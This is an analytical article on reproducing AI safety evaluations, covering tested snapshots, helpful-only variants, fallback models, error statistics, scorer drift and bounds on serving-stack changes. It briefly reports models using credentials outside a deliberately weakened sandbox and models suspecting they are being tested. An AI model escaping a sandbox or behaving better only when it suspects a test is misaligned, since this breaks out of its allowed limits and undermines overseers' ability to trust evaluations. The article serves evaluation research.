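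Training produces many snapshots, and a safety report can mix results from several of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that its results come from the final snapshots unless a section states otherwise. The two products have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic tested Mythos to measure what the model can do and Fable to measure what ordinary users get. However, the introduction describes Mythos 5.1 as having relaxed safeguards, while a later page describes it as having none, so anyone repeating a Mythos result would have to find out which filters, if any, were on.

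Outside testers often get a different model from the one that is deployed. Anthropic gave them different iterations of the 5.1 model, some with harmlessness training and some without. According to the commentator thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of the next release that was better at AI research than the released model. A re-run on the released model might therefore give a lower score even if nothing had changed since the launch.

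OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In a survey response published in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that assessors received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of its o3 model. A launch candidate is probably close to the released model, but only a matching hash would show that the two are the same. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) attributes all its results to a "near-final release checkpoint".

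Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says that Google may update its cards with new evaluations as it improves or revises a model. Anyone citing a score from one of these cards should therefore give the card's date as well as the model's name.

Abraham and Bucknall found that some of Anthropic's dangerous-capability scores are the highest across several snapshots of a model. Using the highest score is sensible for deciding on precautions, but it makes a poor baseline for re-running the evaluation. Suppose five snapshots can each solve half of a large pool of hacking tasks, and the developer tests each on 100 tasks. Chance typically moves each score by 5 points, so the highest of the five will average about 56 per cent. A re-run on the released snapshot will average 50 per cent, so the model will seem to have got worse.

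### Versions without safeguards

A "helpful-only" version of a model lacks safeguards, including the training that teaches the model to refuse. Evaluators use such versions because refusals hide what a model can do. If a model refuses 95 of 100 hacking tasks and completes the other five, its score of 5 per cent doesn't show how many of the 95 it could have done. Someone who finds a jailbreak, or steals the weights and retrains them, may be able to use the abilities that the refusals hid.

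Anthropic tested the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 on running online influence campaigns, and it scored within the range associated with the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models. A customer who repeated the test through the API would be testing a model trained to refuse such work, and could easily get a much lower score.

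According to the consultancy Noze, OpenAI measured its highest cyber scores for GPT-6 Astra without production safeguards, on a version of the model that differs from the one it ships. People outside OpenAI can't reproduce those scores.

Results from a helpful-only version of a model are also hard to tie to the released model by hash. If the developer trains the helpful-only version differently, its weights and hash differ from those of the released model. The developer would have to sign a record stating which snapshot both versions were trained from and how their training differed after that.

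*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes a statement about GPT-4 from ARC, METR's predecessor. ARC said that a reliable judgment would require it to run experiments on the final deployed version and do its own fine-tuning. Testing the final version ties the result to the product, and fine-tuning helps reveal what the safeguards hide.

### When another model answers

A safety evaluation re-run on Fable 5.2 can score replies from a different model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable 5.2's filters block a request, Anthropic serves a reply from Claude Opus 4.8 if the request is about cybersecurity and from Opus 5 if it is about biology.

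Independent testers had already encountered this problem with Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the answer. The API returned a refusal for a blocked request unless the tester had enabled the fallback. Some testers tried to exclude Opus 4.8 and measure Fable alone, while others scored the service as a customer would find it, with refusals and fallbacks included.

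Suppose the filter blocks 600 of 1,000 harmful requests, the fallback model gives harmful replies to 1 per cent of those, and the main model does so for 3 per cent of the other 400. The service then gives 18 harmful replies, or 1.8 per cent. If a looser filter blocks only 240 requests, the total rises to about 25, or 2.5 per cent, although neither model has changed.

System prompts cause a similar problem. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which Anthropic largely dealt with by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service. An evaluator who calls the API without that prompt would test the model without the fix.

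| What the developer tested | Example | What a public re-run would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Final snapshot | Most results for Fable 5.1 | The same weights, behind whatever filters and prompts are now running |
| Early or near-final snapshot | METR's test of Mythos 5.2 | A later snapshot |
| Highest score of several snapshots | Some of Anthropic's dangerous-capability tests | One snapshot, which will usually score lower |
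| Model without production safeguards | GPT-6 Astra's highest cyber scores | The model behind its safeguards |
| Helpful-only version | Mythos 5.1 on influence campaigns | A model trained to refuse |

### How far a repeated score can move by chance

Suppose a report lists harmful replies to 10 of 500 prompts, or 2 per cent. An evaluator runs a test of the same size on the deployed model and gets 20 harmful replies, or 4 per cent. The rate has doubled, but both counts are small.

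The standard error measures how much chance typically moves a result. For the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n prompts, it is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With 0.02, 0.04 and 500, the standard error is 1.08 percentage points, so the observed difference of 2 points is about 1.9 standard errors. If the model hadn't changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large about six times in 100. The usual threshold is five in 100, so the result suggests a change but isn't strong enough to confirm it.

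A test of this size was never likely to settle it. Even if the true rate had doubled from 2 to 4 per cent, two runs of 500 prompts would detect the change only about 46 per cent of the time. To detect it 80 per cent of the time, each run needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 1,140 prompts

where 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent and 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent. The second evaluator usually can't enlarge the developer's run. If that stays at 500 prompts, the re-run needs about 3,300 to reach the same power.

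Comparisons between published results also need to account for chance. Anthropic tested whether its models would use credentials or files placed outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent of more than 1,800 scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent. That difference is about a third of a standard error, so it is not evidence that either model is safer. Mythos 5.1's rate was 21 per cent, which is too far above the other two for chance to explain.

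Evaluators can learn much more from the same 500 prompts if the developer publishes the result for each one. Suppose ten prompts drew harmful replies in the first run and 20 did in the second. If the 20 include all of the original ten, then ten prompts got worse and none got better. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about twice in 1,000 tries, so it is strong evidence of a change. If the 20 include none of the original ten, then 20 prompts got worse and ten got better. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in ten, so it is not strong evidence.

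### Repeated samples and changing scorers

Because replies are partly random, evaluators often ask each prompt several times. Ten replies to each of 500 prompts make 5,000 replies, but a prompt that draws one harmful reply is likely to draw more. The number of independent replies that would be equally informative is

nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of prompts, m is the number of replies to each and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. If ρ is 0.5, the 5,000 replies are worth about 909.

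That count applies to claims about harmful requests in general. Repeated samples help more when testing only whether the model now behaves differently on these 500 prompts, because both runs use the same prompts. With the same ρ and ten replies per prompt, the standard error of the difference falls to about a quarter of a point, so a 2-point gap would be conclusive.

The evaluator must also count failures the same way as the original evaluation. Some reports count a prompt as a failure if any of several attempts draws a harmful reply. Making ten attempts instead of one raises the failure rate from 2 to 18 per cent if every prompt has a 2 per cent chance of drawing a harmful reply, but leaves it at 2 per cent if 10 of 500 prompts always draw one and the rest never do.

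A change of scorer can imitate a change in the model. Evaluators often have a second language model judge the replies, and it makes two kinds of mistake. The measured rate is

hc + (1 − h)w

where h is the true share of harmful replies, c is the share of those that the scorer catches, and w is the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags. Suppose h is 2 per cent throughout. A scorer that catches 90 per cent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of harmless ones gives a rate of 2.0 per cent. A newer scorer that catches 95 per cent and wrongly flags 2.2 per cent gives 4.1 per cent. The rate has doubled because of a small rise in false alarms, and a larger test would only make the error look more certain.

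If the developer kept the March replies, the evaluator can easily check this by scoring them again with the new scorer. Any change in their score comes from the scorer. An evaluator who reaches the scoring model through an alias should do this every time, because the provider may have replaced the model behind the alias.

### What else prevents a repeat

Evaluators keep the best test questions secret so that developers can't train on them. Anyone else who wants to re-run the evaluation has to write new questions, which may be easier or harder than the originals. One solution is for the original evaluator to run the secret questions again whenever the service changes.

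Many reports also leave out how hard the testers tried. Capability scores depend on how long testers spent improving the prompts, what tools they gave the model and how many tokens it could use. In Verma's maths test, raising the limit on reply length from 256 to 512 tokens moved the score by 40 points, so someone repeating a test in good faith could get a score that far from the original if the report omits this setting.

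Agent tests have more parts that can change. If a test asks a model to break into a web server, each run needs the same server version, packages and network. In a later run, the model may fail because a download is no longer available, or succeed because somebody has published the solution. Saving the environment as a container image with a hash prevents most of these problems, but not for tasks that use live websites. Benchmarks also gain new tasks. Noze's table lists GPT-6 Astra at 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, and at 39 per cent on a version labelled June–August 2026.

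The snapshot may also no longer be available. As Abraham and Bucknall point out, fixing the random seed reduces variation within a snapshot but doesn't keep that snapshot in service. Rounding differences between servers can change individual replies even when the snapshot is still available. Some providers' terms of service may also discourage outsiders from running the test.

A re-run can also mislead when the model recognises that it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voice suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a re-run with the same questions could match the published score exactly even though the model behaves worse with users.

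### What testers have managed so far

The best-known case of one developer testing another's models is an exercise that OpenAI and Anthropic published in August 2025. OpenAI explains that each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. This gave new evidence from testers who hadn't built the models, but it didn't repeat a published score. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, so customers were using a different stack from the one tested. By the time the results came out, both companies had released newer models.

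Outside evaluators can also be vague about what they tested. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, a reader asked which GPT-5 model it had used. Sato, who works at METR, replied that it was gpt-5-thinking and agreed that the report should have specified this, but even that name doesn't identify a snapshot.

Tests are easiest to repeat on open-weight models, because a second evaluator can use the same files. Access to those files let vLLM's developers trace most of Kimi K2's failed tool calls to the prompt template. They had to read the template and change the engine, which nobody outside the provider could have done for a closed model.

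### What reporting standards ask for

Two recent proposals, STREAM and Audit Cards, are meant to make evaluation reports more complete. Abraham and Bucknall describe STREAM as a standard for reporting tests of frontier capabilities, and Audit Cards as a structured way to report an evaluation's context and method.

Guidance asks for a model's version more often than for a hash. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to record the model version, while the EU's documentation form suggests a hash only for models that the developer distributes as files. For a closed model, a version name is enough for a re-run if it refers to one fixed snapshot and customers can still call it. Checking that the name still refers to the same snapshot requires a hash, which someone with access to the servers has to compute.

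Abraham and Bucknall checked each provider's latest safety report for three things: a unique identifier for the tested model, continued access to that model through the API, and enough detail on the method for an outsider to repeat the evaluation. A report that lacks any of these fails. This test is stricter and better than checking that a form is complete, because a developer could fill in every field truthfully and retire the tested snapshot a month later.

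Verma wants every score from generated text to come with the length limit, the lengths of the replies, the share cut off by the limit, and the conditions that stop generation. For a safety score, the statistics above are a reason to add the number of replies per prompt, the exact version of the scorer, and the result for each item. A developer who can't publish harmful replies could still publish a numbered list of passes and failures without revealing the questions.

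### Bounding the change without scoring again

A company that moves a tested model to a new engine may want to know, without repeating the whole evaluation, how far the model's safety score could shift. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (Kulynych and Asoodeh, 2026) shows how to calculate limits on that shift from the probabilities that the old and new serving stacks give to the same replies.

Let Q be the distribution of replies on the tested stack and P the distribution on the new one. For each reply, the ratio L = P/Q shows how much more likely the new stack is to produce it. The method assumes the worst case, in which the harmful replies are the ones whose probability rose most. The upper boundary is

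g(α) = max E_P[f], over all scoring rules f from 0 to 1 with E_Q[f] ≤ α

where α is the score on the tested stack and E is an average. Because g covers every possible scoring rule, nobody has to score the new stack's replies.

To estimate g, the company samples replies from the tested stack, calculates L for each and sorts them from highest to lowest. It then adds up the ratios from the top until it has covered a share α of the replies, and divides by the total of all the ratios. Suppose ten replies have these ratios:

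1.5, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5

The ratios add up to 10. If one reply in ten was harmful on the tested stack, the rate on the new stack could be anywhere from 5 per cent, if that reply had the ratio of 0.5, to 15 per cent, if it had the ratio of 1.5. Ten replies are too few for a real estimate, but the steps are the same for thousands.

Older methods reduce the difference between two distributions to one number and allow the score to move that far in either direction. The total variation distance in this example is 0.11, which gives limits of 0 and 21 per cent. The boundary is narrower because it depends on the starting score, and the advantage is greatest near 0 or 100 per cent, where most safety scores are.

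Kulynych and Asoodeh tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran the original model at 16-bit precision in Hugging Face's software, then considered three deployments: vLLM, an 8-bit copy and a 4-bit AWQ copy. They measured how often each complied with harmful requests, using 100 or 200 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, and compared these rates with the calculated limits.

For the move to vLLM, the limits were fairly narrow, staying within 5 percentage points of the original score on the StrongREJECT benchmark. They were loose for the quantised copies, but the 4-bit copy's rate on another benchmark, HarmBench, came close to the lower limit, so the looseness doesn't mean the method failed. Kulynych and Asoodeh suggest treating a wide interval as a sign that the model may need a new audit.

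Long replies probably contribute to the looseness, because small differences per token compound. Replies in the experiment could be up to 512 tokens long. Suppose the two stacks' log probabilities typically differ by 0.01 per token and the differences are independent and roughly normal. A 2 per cent rate of harmful replies could then rise to at most about 3.4 per cent. If the typical difference is 0.05, the limit is about 18 per cent, which is too high to be reassuring.

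The method can also bound the effect of changing how a service selects replies. If a provider generates N replies and sends the one that a ranking program scores highest, a harmful rate of α can rise to at most 1 − (1 − α)^N, whatever the model or ranking program. With four replies, a rate of 2 per cent could rise to 7.8 per cent if the program scored harmful replies above harmless ones.

For other changes, the company needs both stacks' probabilities for every token of each reply. A company running an open-weight model or a provider comparing its own servers can get these, but a customer of a closed API usually can't. The limits are estimated from samples, and they start from a tested score that has its own margin of error. They also don't account for a separate filter being switched off, unless the calculation includes the filter's effect. The homework company could use the method as a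 cheap first check after an engine update, then run the 1,000 requests again if the limits were wide.

### Assessors inside the company

People with inside access could avoid many of these obstacles, because they might see the retired snapshots, the helpful-only versions, the test questions and the production settings. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

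OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire a month later. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering model checkpoints, source code, evaluation data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment evaluations after training.

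The published terms don't commit either company to letting assessors compare the tested model with the one customers use. METR's access at Anthropic looks broad enough that it could probably ask for the hashes in an evaluation record and on a production server. But without customer data, it couldn't check which configuration answered particular customers' requests. OpenAI's list includes material that would identify a tested checkpoint, but according to the company's post, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Those are important places to look for dangerous behaviour, but they don't include the servers customers use, such as the homework helper's.

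OpenAI's terms are also narrower in other ways. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the company can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that Transluce can use only pre-approved models, documents and researchers. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined.

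Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Access to messages would help here because engineers might discuss a switch to a quantised copy in them before anyone recorded it in a change log.

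Time is another limit. The team that investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, even though it considered their judgment much worse than that of human researchers. Checking a hash is far easier than reconstructing an incident, but a large service has thousands of machines and may change its configuration many times a day.

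Spot checks could make the work manageable. An assessor could pick a production machine at random, have it hash the weights in memory, read its prompt and filter settings, and compare these with the evaluation record. If a tenth of the machines were running something else, 30 checks would have only about a 4 per cent chance of finding none of them. The assessor would have to choose the machines without warning and confirm that the hashing program was genuine.

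Attested hardware can do the same comparison for every reply, without requiring customers to trust an assessor or the provider's staff. It can't show whether the evaluation was good, whether a new filter matters, or why the developer chose one snapshot's score over another's. An assessor can judge those things but can't watch every request. Assessors could therefore help most by signing a statement that connects the evaluated version, including any helpful-only variant, to the measurement that the production hardware reports. Customers could then check each reply against that measurement, even after the assessment ends.
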